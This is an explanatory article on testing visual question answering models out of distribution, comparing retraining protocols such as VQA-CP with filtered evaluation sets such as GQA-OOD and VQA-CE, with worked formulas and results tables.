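# Testing Pretrained Models Out of Distribution Without Retraining: Benefits and Limits

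## What does it mean to test a model out of distribution, and when does that require retraining?

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples, the training set, and test it on another, the test set. If both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that one process produced them and they differ only by chance, the test is *in-distribution*. If the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, the test is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Developers run OOD tests because the data a model is used on rarely match its training data, and because a model can score well in-distribution by relying on patterns that hold only in that distribution.

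Researchers can set up an OOD test from existing data in two ways. In a *retraining protocol*, they change the training set, train a new model and test it where the regularities in the training data no longer hold. With a *filtered evaluation set*, they leave the model unchanged and score it on a subset of the existing test items, selected by a stated rule. Researchers have used both methods on closely related visual question answering (VQA) data, which makes VQA a good task for comparing them.

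### Visual question answering and the language prior

In VQA, a model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and must answer, usually in a single word. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset with three questions for each of 204,721 photographs from the MS COCO collection and ten human answers to each question. An answer earns one mark if at least three of the ten people gave it, and otherwise a third of a mark for each person who did. "Accuracy" in VQA is the average of these marks.

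Their results already showed that a model could answer many questions without the image. A *blind model*, which receives only the question, scored 50.39% in its stronger version, against 57.75% for their best model with the image. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. People who had to answer without the image scored 40.81% (on a different part of the test data), less than the blind model, which had the advantage of training on the annotators' habits. The distribution of answers given the question alone is the *language prior*, and it was strong in this dataset. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest would score 87%, because people wrote their questions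 while looking at the picture and seldom asked about things that were not in it.

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the prior by collecting more images. For each question, they showed annotators 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image–question pairs. The balancing is incomplete, since annotators found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new picture had the same answer as the old one. A blind model scored 48.21% when trained and tested on the original data, and still scored 43.01% when trained and tested on the balanced data. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*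 (2019) reports that "2" remained the answer to 27% of the "how many" questions in the VQA v2 training set.

### Shortcuts, and why a random split rewards them

The language prior is one kind of *shortcut*, a regularity in the data that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Other shortcuts use the image as well. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question and a few objects detected in the image. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is correct for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matches and 98.97% of the 291 it matches in the validation set, which is held out for evaluation.

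One of the failures is on the question "What sport field is in the background?" The picture shows a racket in front of a soccer field. Two trained VQA models answered "tennis", and a blind model answered "baseball". A *counterexample* is a test item like this one, where the shortcuts that match it give the wrong answer.

The rule ignores word order and where things are in the picture, so it cannot separate a question about the game from a question about the background. A model that relies on it lacks part of the ability that VQA is supposed to measure. This may not look like a fault, since the rule works 98% of the time and a person would also take a racket as evidence of tennis. It also barely lowers the average score, because the model loses only three items in the validation set.

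This is a general weakness of in-distribution testing. For decades, researchers typically split their data at random into a training part and a test part (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). Both parts then have roughly the same share of racket pictures with "tennis" as the answer, so a model that learned this pattern in training also scores better on the test by using it. VQA v2 inherits its split from MS COCO, but its training and test parts also have similar distributions (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Visual Question Answering*), so the effect is much the same.

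In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all solve the in-distribution test, so no amount of in-distribution testing can show which one a network has learned.

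*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally explains why training would settle on the wrong rule. It defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended function on the whole training domain but has a shorter description, so any learner that prefers simple rules will prefer the shortcut. Real VQA data fit this definition only loosely, because the racket rule has exceptions in the training set, but they are so few that a learner loses little by ignoring them.

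Random splits overestimate a model's performance on new data by widely varying amounts. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with newly sampled text from similar sources on seven language tasks. On one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a classifier made 80% fewer errors than a random baseline under a random split, but only 45% fewer on the new text. On part-of-speech tagging, the drop was from 96.2% to 92.7%.

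### Which training data count

So far "the training data" has meant one dataset, but many current models are trained in stages. *Pretraining* uses a large, general dataset, and *fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a specific task. ViLBERT, one of the two models that answered "tennis" above, was pretrained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images, and then fine-tuned on VQA v2.

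A test set can therefore be in-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data and out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the pretraining data, or the reverse. Hupkes and colleagues ask researchers to state where in the sequence of training and testing the shift occurs. For models pretrained on very large multimodal datasets, *OODBench* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data as ill-defined, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, argue that a list of classes fixed in advance no longer captures what such a model can recognize. The definitions below assume that the tester knows the training distribution, at least for the relevant stage.

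### The two protocols as formulas

A learning algorithm $A$ is the whole recipe (architecture, training objective, settings) that turns a training set into a model. Training on the original data $D$ gives the model $f = A(D)$. We denote $f$'s average accuracy on items drawn from a distribution $Q$ by $\mathrm{Acc}_Q(f)$.

In a retraining protocol the designer builds a modified training set $D'$ and a test distribution $Q$ such that some regularity in $D'$ fails under $Q$. The quantity of interest is

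$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q(A(D')).$$

VQA-CP, for example, reassigns the items of VQA v2 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Researchers then train a new model on the new training set, using the same recipe as the original model $f$, and test that model instead of $f$.

With a filtered evaluation set the designer starts from existing test items and a rule that selects a subset $S$ of them. If $m_i(f)$ is the mark that $f$ earns on item $i$, the quantity of interest is

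$$\mathrm{Acc}(f \mid S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} m_i(f).$$

GQA-OOD and VQA-CE both take this form. GQA-OOD keeps the questions with rare answers from GQA, another VQA dataset, and VQA-CE keeps the counterexamples in the VQA v2 validation set.

$S$ is out-of-distribution even though every item in it comes from an in-distribution test set, because selecting the items creates the shift. "Tennis" is the right answer for 288 of the 291 validation items that match the racket rule. It is wrong for the other three, the counterexamples, so within that subset the relation between question, image and answer differs sharply from the one in the training data.

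### What filtering does to a score

Let $p$ be the share of the evaluation items that fall in $S$. The marks on the full set are the marks on $S$ plus the marks on the remaining items, and dividing by the number of items gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} = p \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_S + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ is short for $\mathrm{Acc}(f \mid S)$. The identity is only bookkeeping, but it limits what a filtered score can be. Suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 items, a filter selects 200 of them ($p = 0.2$), and every item is simply right or wrong. The three models in this table are invented:

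| Invented model | Correct in S (of 200) | Correct in the rest (of 800) | Acc_S | Acc_rest | Acc_all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 620 | 60% | 77.5% | 74% |
| Y | 80 | 660 | 40% | 82.5% | 74% |
| Z | 0 | 740 | 0% | 92.5% | 74% |

The three models are indistinguishable on the full set. Without any training, the filter shows that X does best on $S$ and that Z gets everything in $S$ wrong, as a model that always followed the shortcuts would if $S$ consisted of counterexamples.

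But filtering adds no data. The tester already had all 1,000 items and each model's answers to them, and anyone who knows $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}}$, $p$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ can calculate $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rest}}$. Filtering splits an existing score into parts. What we learn from the split depends on the rule used to choose $S$, and $S$ can't include any situation missing from the original evaluation set.

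The same arithmetic helps check claims of improvement. If a new version of Y gains ten points on $S$ and does equally well on the rest, its overall accuracy should rise by two points. If overall accuracy has not changed, the new version must have lost 2.5 points on the rest.

No such identity relates a retraining result to the original model, because $A(D')$ and $A(D)$ are different functions, and the score of one is not a component of any average for the other. Retraining on rearranged data is also no substitute for new data. Søgaard and colleagues trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, a deliberately harsh split, yet on five of their seven tasks it still overestimated performance on newly sampled text.

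### Judging a method or judging a model

The practical difference is what is being tested. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction for ordinary in-distribution error, between the error of the one model fitted to the actual training set and the average error of the fitting algorithm over many possible training sets. The first matters most to someone about to deploy that model, while the second may matter more to a researcher comparing algorithms. The two errors can differ even without any distribution shift. For linear regression, Bates et al. prove that cross-validation, which repeatedly refits a model on parts of the data and tests it on the rest, estimates the algorithm's average error more closely than the error of the model fitted to the actual training set.

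The VQA v2 experiments illustrate how much changing the training data can affect a score. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, trained on the original data, scored 60.36% on the original validation set and 54.22% on the balanced one. When Goyal and colleagues retrained it on an equally large sample of balanced data, it scored 56.08% on the balanced validation set. Someone using the original model needs the 54.22% figure, because the 56.08% measures what the training recipe can achieve with better data, not how the original model performs.

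Researchers can test a claim about a finished model, such as "this model relies on rackets to answer questions about sport", without retraining the model. They need test items on which relying on the racket leads to a wrong answer. Testing a claim about a training method does require training a new model, because a *bias-reduction method* (a training method meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts) has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Researchers don't have to change the training data, though, because they can test the new model on a filtered set instead of a changed distribution.

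Retraining also helps when there are too few held-out counterexamples. The racket rule fails on three validation items, far too few to measure anything by themselves. It also fails on about 13 training items (1.95% of 667), but the existing model has already trained on those with their correct answers, so a test on them would partly measure memory. A researcher willing to retrain can move them into the test set and train a new model without them.

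## What does retraining on a modified training set measure?

VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") is the best-known retraining protocol in visual question answering. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP v1 from the first VQA dataset and VQA-CP v2 from VQA v2. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes them as the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models.

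### Rearranging the data

For VQA-CP v2, Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation sets of VQA v2. They couldn't use the official test set because its answers are not public. Each question in the pool has one of 65 types, based on its first few words, such as "what color is the" or "is there a". Questions with the same type and the same correct answer form a group. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white.

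A greedy procedure then sends each group, as a whole, to either the training set or the test set:

1. Take the next group and put it in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
2. List the words in the question types and answers of the test groups that no training group covers yet. Find the unassigned group that covers most of them and put it in the training set.
3. Repeat until the test set holds about a third of the data, and put everything left over in the training set.

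The second step keeps the benchmark from testing unfamiliar vocabulary. In VQA-CP v2, 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions also appear in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers.

The resulting training set has about 438,000 questions on 121,000 images, and the test set has about 220,000 questions on 98,000 images. VQA has only 204,721 images in total, so thousands must appear in both sets, with different questions. This overlap fits the design's purpose, which was to change the distribution of answers for each question type but not the distribution of images.

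Each group goes entirely to the training set or the test set, so no combination of question type and correct answer occurs in both. If the "white" answers to "what color is the" are in the training set, "white" is never the correct answer to a test question of that type. The effect is drastic for yes/no questions because they have only two likely answers. If the "no" answers to "is there a" are in the training set, the correct answer to nearly every test question of that type is "yes".

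### The first results

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested six methods on VQA v2, then trained them again on VQA-CP v2 and tested them there. The accuracies are percentages:

| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Blind model | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Basic model with image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
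| Neural Module Networks (NMN) | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The method in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, since its answer is never correct there. It scores slightly higher because annotators sometimes disagreed, and a minority answer can earn partial credit. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than guessing at random. It fell much less on "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number (51.76% to 40.57%). SAN was slightly ahead of NMN on VQA v2 but 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP.

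Later models also lost accuracy. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports drops of at least 22% for every model it tested that uses the Transformer architecture, and concludes that such models still overfit to the answer priors in their training data. (A pretrained model may have met the missing combinations elsewhere, which is a separate problem.)

In the table above, the size of a method's drop doesn't match how much it relies on shortcuts, although *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal evaluation, states that on VQA-CP "performance drops directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". The first method relies entirely on a shortcut, yet it has the smallest drop of the six, almost the same as MCB's. The blind model and SAN both lost 27.06 points, although only SAN receives the image. Relative losses make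 more sense here because a method that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose: the first method lost 73% of its original score, the blind model 63%, SAN 52% and MCB 39%.

There is also a problem with the subtraction itself, because the two columns describe different models. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, made it possible to see how much this matters. They set aside 8,000 items from the VQA-CP training set before training, which gave them an in-distribution test for the retrained model. Their baseline was UpDn, a standard attention model that weighs the objects detected in an image according to the question. UpDn scored 59.93% when trained and tested on VQA v2. Retrained on VQA-CP, it scored 38.82% on the OOD test set and 64.73% on the held-out items. The usual comparison therefore splits into two parts:

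$$\underbrace{59.93 - 38.82}_{21.11} = \underbrace{(59.93 - 64.73)}_{-4.80} + \underbrace{(64.73 - 38.82)}_{25.91}.$$

The last term compares one model under two distributions, which is what an OOD test should do. The term before it compares two models, each tested on its own distribution. This earlier term is negative, probably because the answers in the VQA-CP training data are more lopsided, which makes in-distribution questions easier to answer by guessing. For this model, the usual comparison understates the effect of the shift by almost five points.

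### What control over the shift buys

The main advantage of VQA-CP is that the experimenters know which regularity fails at test time, because they made it fail. Unfamiliar images or words can explain little of the drop. VQA-CP v2 also has about 220,000 test questions for which the training prior is misleading, whereas the VQA v2 validation set had three counterexamples to the racket rule.

Retraining also lets researchers test whether a learning algorithm still learns to use the image when the common answers in its training set poorly predict the answers in the test set.

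Agrawal and colleagues used the benchmark this way to test GVQA, a model they built from SAN. GVQA has separate components for recognizing what is in the image and for deciding what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN. Almost all of the gain was on yes/no questions (57.99% against 38.35%), and the two models scored about the same on "other" questions (22.14% against 21.74%). GVQA scored lower than SAN when trained on VQA v2 (48.24% against 52.02%).

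They then repeated the VQA-CP comparison on three more splits made with different random seeds. GVQA won on all four splits, but its lead ranged from 4.8 to 11.1 points, depending largely on which groups were in the test set. Most later work used a single split.

### Guessing the opposite of the training answer

Teney and colleagues found three practices in the use of VQA-CP that undermined it as a test of generalization. The most basic was relying on how the benchmark was built. For a given question type, answers that are common in the training set are rare in the test set, and vice versa. Most methods published for VQA-CP benefited from this roughly inverse relationship, whether or not their designers intended it. Some even relied on the question-type labels that Agrawal and colleagues had used to build the split.

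To test how accurately one could guess answers from this knowledge alone, Teney and colleagues wrote a procedure that ignores the image and all but the first words of the question. For each question type, it counts how often each answer occurs in the training set, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its count.

In a hypothetical example, 90% of the training answers for some question type are "no" and 10% are "yes", and the test set has the opposite proportions. Guessing in the training proportions is right in $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of the test cases. Guessing in proportion to the reciprocals of the training proportions gives "yes" 90% of the time and is right in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the test cases.

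On yes/no questions in the VQA-CP v2 test set, ordinary random guessing scored 25.87%, inverted guessing scored 83.25%, and the best published result in the comparison was 72.78%. On number questions, inverted guessing scored 49.30% and the best published result was 31.12%. Inverted guessing scored only 0.02% on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers, but its overall accuracy of 31.81% was still slightly higher than GVQA's.

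Another of their baselines takes a trained UpDn model and replaces its top answer to every question with its second choice. This raised accuracy on the OOD test set from 38.82% to 40.61%, and on yes/no questions from 42.98% to 82.44%. But overall accuracy on the held-out in-distribution items fell from 64.73% to 30.90%. A researcher who measured only OOD test accuracy would count the change as an improvement and miss this loss.

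A bias-reduction method can score higher without explicitly inverting the training bias. Many such methods only weaken the link between the question and the predicted answer. When the usual training answer is almost always wrong on the test, any shift away from it helps, whether or not the model has learned to use more information from the image.

### Choosing a model on the test set

Researchers normally use a validation set to make choices about training a neural network, such as when to stop and how strongly to apply a bias-reduction method, and keep the test set for the final measurement. VQA-CP has no official validation set. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, relay the explanation from earlier users of the benchmark that it is hard to vary the answers to yes/no questions across more than two sets. If the training set leans towards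 "no" and the test set towards "yes", a third set must lean the same way as one of them or not lean at all.

Most researchers instead chose their models on the test set. This leaks information about the shift, since the setting that scores highest there may be the one that best matches the inverted answers. The risk is greater than with a random split, where the best settings for the test data are usually close to those for the training data.

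Grand and Belinkov acknowledged this problem. They held out 10% of the training data to decide when to stop training, but the held-out score did not predict the OOD score. On VQA-CP v1, the settings that did better on the test set tended to do worse on the held-out data. They chose their final models by test-set score so that their results would be comparable with earlier work, and they published scores for a wide range of settings.

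Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, measured how much the choice of data for model selection can matter. They compared UpDn with SSL, a bias-reduction method that adds an auxiliary task to UpDn to balance the training data. When they selected both models on the OOD test data, SSL averaged 47.32% over nine OOD test sets and UpDn averaged 47.08%. When they selected both on in-distribution validation data, SSL averaged 45.62% and UpDn 46.80%. The differences are small, but SSL would have counted as a success in the first comparison and a failure in the second. For the other two models they tried, the choice of selection data changed the score by 0.3 points or less.

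### Measuring in-distribution accuracy on a second model

An improvement on OOD data is of little use if the model gets much worse on ordinary data, so most papers on VQA-CP also report in-distribution accuracy. They usually obtained it by training the method again on VQA v2 and testing it there. But retraining produces a different model, and the one with the good OOD score may have lost far more in-distribution accuracy than the retrained one.

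Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple bias-reduction method, the random-image regularizer. During training, the model sees each question twice, once with its own image $v_i$ and once with an image $\tilde v_i$ taken at random from another question. With the right image, it learns to give the correct answer $a_i$ as usual. With the random image, it incurs a penalty equal to the probability it assigns to the correct answer, since there is now no visual evidence for that answer. Training minimizes

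$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(q_i, v_i),\, a_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i p_f\big(a_i \mid q_i, \tilde v_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, $p_f$ is the probability the model assigns and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model that guesses from the question alone gives the same answer with either image, so it pays the penalty whenever its guess is correct.

With $\lambda = 12$, which Teney and colleagues picked because it gave the best overall score on the test set (deliberately following the practice they were criticizing), UpDn's accuracy changed as follows:

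| Trained on | Tested on | Without regularizer | With regularizer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | OOD test set | 38.82% | 55.37% | +16.55 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Held-out in-distribution items | 64.73% | 54.24% | −10.49 |
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 validation set | 59.93% | 57.24% | −2.69 |

The OOD score was higher than that of any published method in their comparison. Researchers following the usual practice would report the first and last rows, so the method would seem to gain more than 16 points and lose less than three. The middle row shows the loss for the model that achieved the gain.

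The regularizer does much more harm on in-distribution questions with VQA-CP than with VQA v2 because it suppresses whatever prior the training data contain. The prior in VQA-CP is strong, while the paired images in VQA v2 leave less of one to suppress.

The breakdown by question type is also evidence against an improvement in visual ability. On the OOD test set, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 83.89%, almost exactly the accuracy of inverted guessing. Accuracy rose from 12.18% to 41.60% on number questions, but only from 43.95% to 44.20% on "other" questions. On the held-out "other" questions, it fell by more than five points.

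Retraining on VQA v2 sometimes reveals that a method lowers in-distribution accuracy. Grand and Belinkov added a second network that tries to predict the answer from the main model's encoding of the question, and trained the main model to make that prediction fail. Their best version on VQA-CP v2 raised OOD accuracy from 38.80% to 42.33%. Accuracy on held-out training data fell from 67.76% to 56.90%, and the copies retrained on VQA v2 had a similar loss, from 63.27% to 51.92%. The retrained copy can therefore be a fair guide to the original model's in-distribution accuracy, but only for some methods, and identifying them requires held-out data.

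### Attending to the wrong regions

Other bias-reduction methods try to improve *visual grounding*, the model's use of the parts of the image that matter for the question. Two well-known ones, HINT and SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to regions marked as relevant in human annotations. Both raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points, and the natural explanation was better visual grounding.

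Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by giving the methods wrong annotations. One version inverted the human importance scores, so that training directed the model to the irrelevant regions. Another assigned scores at random, and a third drew new random scores on every pass through the data. UpDn alone scored 40.1% on the VQA-CP v2 test set. With HINT, it scored 48.2% with the human annotations, 48.0% with the inverted ones and 48.1% with either kind of random score. With SCR, it scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in all four cases. The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. On about 90% of the test questions, the HINT model trained on human annotations and its variants were either both right or both wrong.

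Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model forget the training prior. HINT lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. They then built a method that uses no visual guidance and, alongside the normal training, trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero. It reached 48.9% on the test set when applied to only 1% of the training data. Teney and colleagues object that the human annotations used in the experiment exist only for a subset of the training questions. The answers in that subset happen to be distributed more like those in the test set, so fine-tuning on it could help regardless of what the annotations contain. The zeroing method helps answer this objection because it does not need that subset and gained about as much.

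The results differed by question type. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human annotations and 45.1% with random scores. On yes/no questions, it scored 70.3% with human annotations and 74.7% with random scores, and the two differences cancelled out in the total. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so the advantage on "other" questions may be noise, or it may be a small real benefit of relying on the relevant regions. Models trained with the correct annotations did rely on those regions more often than the other versions, but about 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were still poorly grounded by the measure Shrestha and colleagues used.

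Later work suggests that grounding methods can help under better conditions. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined several training objectives based on human annotations and improved both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. The improvement disappeared with random annotations.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the VQA models in these experiments often lack the visual information they need to answer. The models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or mislabels the object the question is about. In their data from GQA, only 26% of the OOD test questions came with all the necessary visual information. Under the usual conditions, VisFIS raised UpDn's OOD accuracy from 43.18% to 44.06%. When Reich and Schultz supplied the missing information during training and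 tested only on questions with complete information, VisFIS raised it from 62.54% to 68.84%. A model can't learn to look at an object that is missing from its input, so the weak results of earlier grounding methods may partly be due to the detector.

### Repairing the protocol

Teney and colleagues did not advise abandoning VQA-CP. They recommended testing the same model on both OOD data and about 8,000 items held out from its training set. They also recommended focusing on questions in the "other" category, which are much harder to guess correctly, and checking where an improvement comes from before claiming better generalization.

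These changes make the results easier to interpret. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on "other" questions alone, the random-image regularizer at its best setting ($\lambda = 4$) raised OOD accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered held-out accuracy by 2.25 points. This trade-off is much more modest than the overall scores had suggested. Gradient supervision, which trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised OOD accuracy from 43.33% to 44.70% and held-out accuracy from 54.74% to 56.10%. Inverted guessing scored 0.06%. Used this way, VQA-CP can be used to distinguish a small real gain from an exploit, although differences this small should be averaged over several training runs, as Teney and colleagues also advise.

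For future benchmarks, they called for several kinds and strengths of shift. A method that only counteracts the language prior would then not help where some other regularity fails, or where the training prior still holds. The data used by Reich and Schultz partly meet this request. The splits follow the VQA-CP principle, but they pair one training set with a development set, an in-distribution test set and an OOD test set.

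Si and colleagues went further with VQA-VS, a new division of VQA v2 with one randomly drawn training set, in-distribution validation and test sets, and nine OOD test sets. Each OOD set targets a different kind of shortcut, based on words in the question, objects in the image, or both. They left the training distribution unchanged and built each OOD set by filtering the test items for rare answers. This solves the problem of the second copy, because every score comes from the same model, but it gives up the modified training set. Several methods that had done well on VQA-CP lost their advantage on the nine OOD sets.

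### Which faults come from retraining itself

The near-perfect inversion of answers between training and test is a flaw specific to VQA-CP. It occurs because the dataset puts each group of questions with the same type and answer entirely in one split or the other. A designer could instead divide the groups between the splits in varying proportions, so that the common training answer is sometimes still correct at test time and answering the opposite no longer works. Keeping the groups whole also makes it very hard to create a separate OOD validation set.

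Users chose to select models on the test set and to measure in-distribution accuracy on a second model, though the benchmark encouraged both. Holding out 8,000 of the about 438,000 questions makes the second model unnecessary, and any retraining protocol can include such a set from the start.

Any public protocol of this kind still carries some risk of exploitation. Its users receive the modified training set and a description of the shift before they design their methods, so they can tune a method to that shift without looking at any test item. A model finished before the test existed can't have been designed around it.

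The result of retraining depends on the modified training data, and no repair removes this limit. Teney and colleagues applied the same regularizer, with the same weight, to the same architecture, and it lowered in-distribution accuracy by 10.49 points when they trained on VQA-CP and by 2.69 points when they trained on VQA v2. A developer who trained a model on VQA v2 therefore can't infer its OOD accuracy from a VQA-CP result, however careful the experiment was.

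## How can an existing model be tested by filtering the evaluation set?

The meaning of a filtered test's score depends on how the items are chosen. GQA-OOD selects questions whose correct answers are unusual for their context, such as a question about the color of a blue rose. VQA-CE selects questions on which simple rules found in the training data give the wrong answer, such as the one about the soccer field behind the racket. Each set can test any model trained on the dataset it was filtered from.

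### GQA-OOD: answers that are rare in their context

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, which is built from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions about real photographs. GQA's questions were generated automatically from annotations that list the objects in each picture, their attributes and their relations. GQA also sorts questions into *local groups* by the type of question and the thing it asks about. Questions about the color of a rose and the color of a violet belong to different local groups, so "red" can be a common answer in one and a rare answer in the other. VQA-CP classifies questions only by their first words, so it would treat these as the same type.

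The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the evaluation questions into their local groups.
2. Keep only the groups in which some answers are much more common than others.
3. In each remaining group, count how often each answer occurs. Answers that occur at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer form the *tail*, and the others form the *head*.

The second step uses normalized entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. If a group has $d$ different answers and answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of its questions, then

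$$\bar e = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i .$$

This measure equals 1 when all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer becomes dominant. Kervadec and colleagues keep groups with a value below 0.9, a threshold they set empirically. A group with only two answers is kept if the more common one accounts for more than about 68% of the questions.

To illustrate the calculation used in GQA-OOD, suppose a group contains 100 questions about the color of roses. The answer is "red" for 60 questions, "white" for 20, "pink" for 12, "yellow" for 6 and "blue" for 2. The entropy is about 1.13, and dividing by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ gives 0.70, so GQA-OOD keeps the group. With 100 questions and five answers, the average count is 20, so the cut-off is $1.2 \times 20 = 24$. Only "red" is above the cut-off, so the head has 60 questions and the tail has 40.

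"White" is in the tail although it is the second most common answer, so the default tail is fairly broad. A lower multiplier, which Kervadec and colleagues call $\alpha$, restricts it to rarer answers:

| Multiplier α | Cut-off | Tail answers in the invented group | Tail questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 24 | white, pink, yellow, blue | 40 |
| 0.7 | 14 | pink, yellow, blue | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | yellow, blue | 8 |
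| 0.2 | 4 | blue | 2 |

At $\alpha = 3$, the cut-off would be 60 and the tail would contain the whole group.

GQA-OOD applies this procedure to two evaluation sets. In GQA's validation set, the entropy filter keeps only 3,849 of 36,832 groups, but these are large and contain 51,045 of the 132,062 questions, with 33,882 in the head and 17,163 in the tail. The filter reduces GQA's smaller test set, testdev, from 12,578 questions to 2,796, with 1,733 in the head and 1,063 in the tail. Open questions make up a larger share of GQA-OOD than of GQA because questions with two possible answers are easier to balance and the filter removes more of them.

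### What GQA-OOD found for ordinary models

The benchmark reports accuracy on the tail (*acc-tail*), the head (*acc-head*) and both together (*acc-all*). It also reports the relative gap,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{acc-head} - \text{acc-tail}}{\text{acc-tail}}.$$

Kervadec and colleagues trained seven models on GQA's ordinary training set and tested them on testdev. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Acc-all | Acc-head | Acc-tail | Relative gap |
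|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for a broad question group | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| LSTM, a blind neural network | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 14.8 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

Every model did worse on the tail than on the head. The two methods that ignore the image had by far the largest relative gaps, as expected if the gap measures how much a model relies on common answers. The method in the first row got some tail questions right because it uses GQA's broader groups, and the most common answer in a broad group can be rare in a local one.

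LXMERT, a Transformer pretrained on about nine million question–image pairs, was the most accurate of the seven models on both common answers (the head) and rare ones (the tail). It beat UpDn by 8.6 points on the head and 7.7 on the tail, so its advantage was no greater on rare answers, and its relative gap between head and tail was almost the same as UpDn's. Kervadec and colleagues nonetheless take its high tail accuracy as evidence that pretrained Transformers are more robust.

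The split can also change which of two models scores higher. MCAN is 0.6 points ahead of BAN4 overall but 0.7 points behind on the tail. The tail difference is too small to show which model is better there, since tail accuracy varied by about half a point between training runs and the standard error with 1,063 questions is about 1.5 points.

Another comparison in the paper is less convincing. MMN and LXMERT both scored 59.6% on all of GQA, and Kervadec and colleagues conclude from the tail scores that MMN has more trouble with infrequent answers. But MMN trails LXMERT by 1.8 points on the tail and by 2.2 points on the head. It does worse on the imbalanced groups as a whole, and the rarity of the answer does not explain why.

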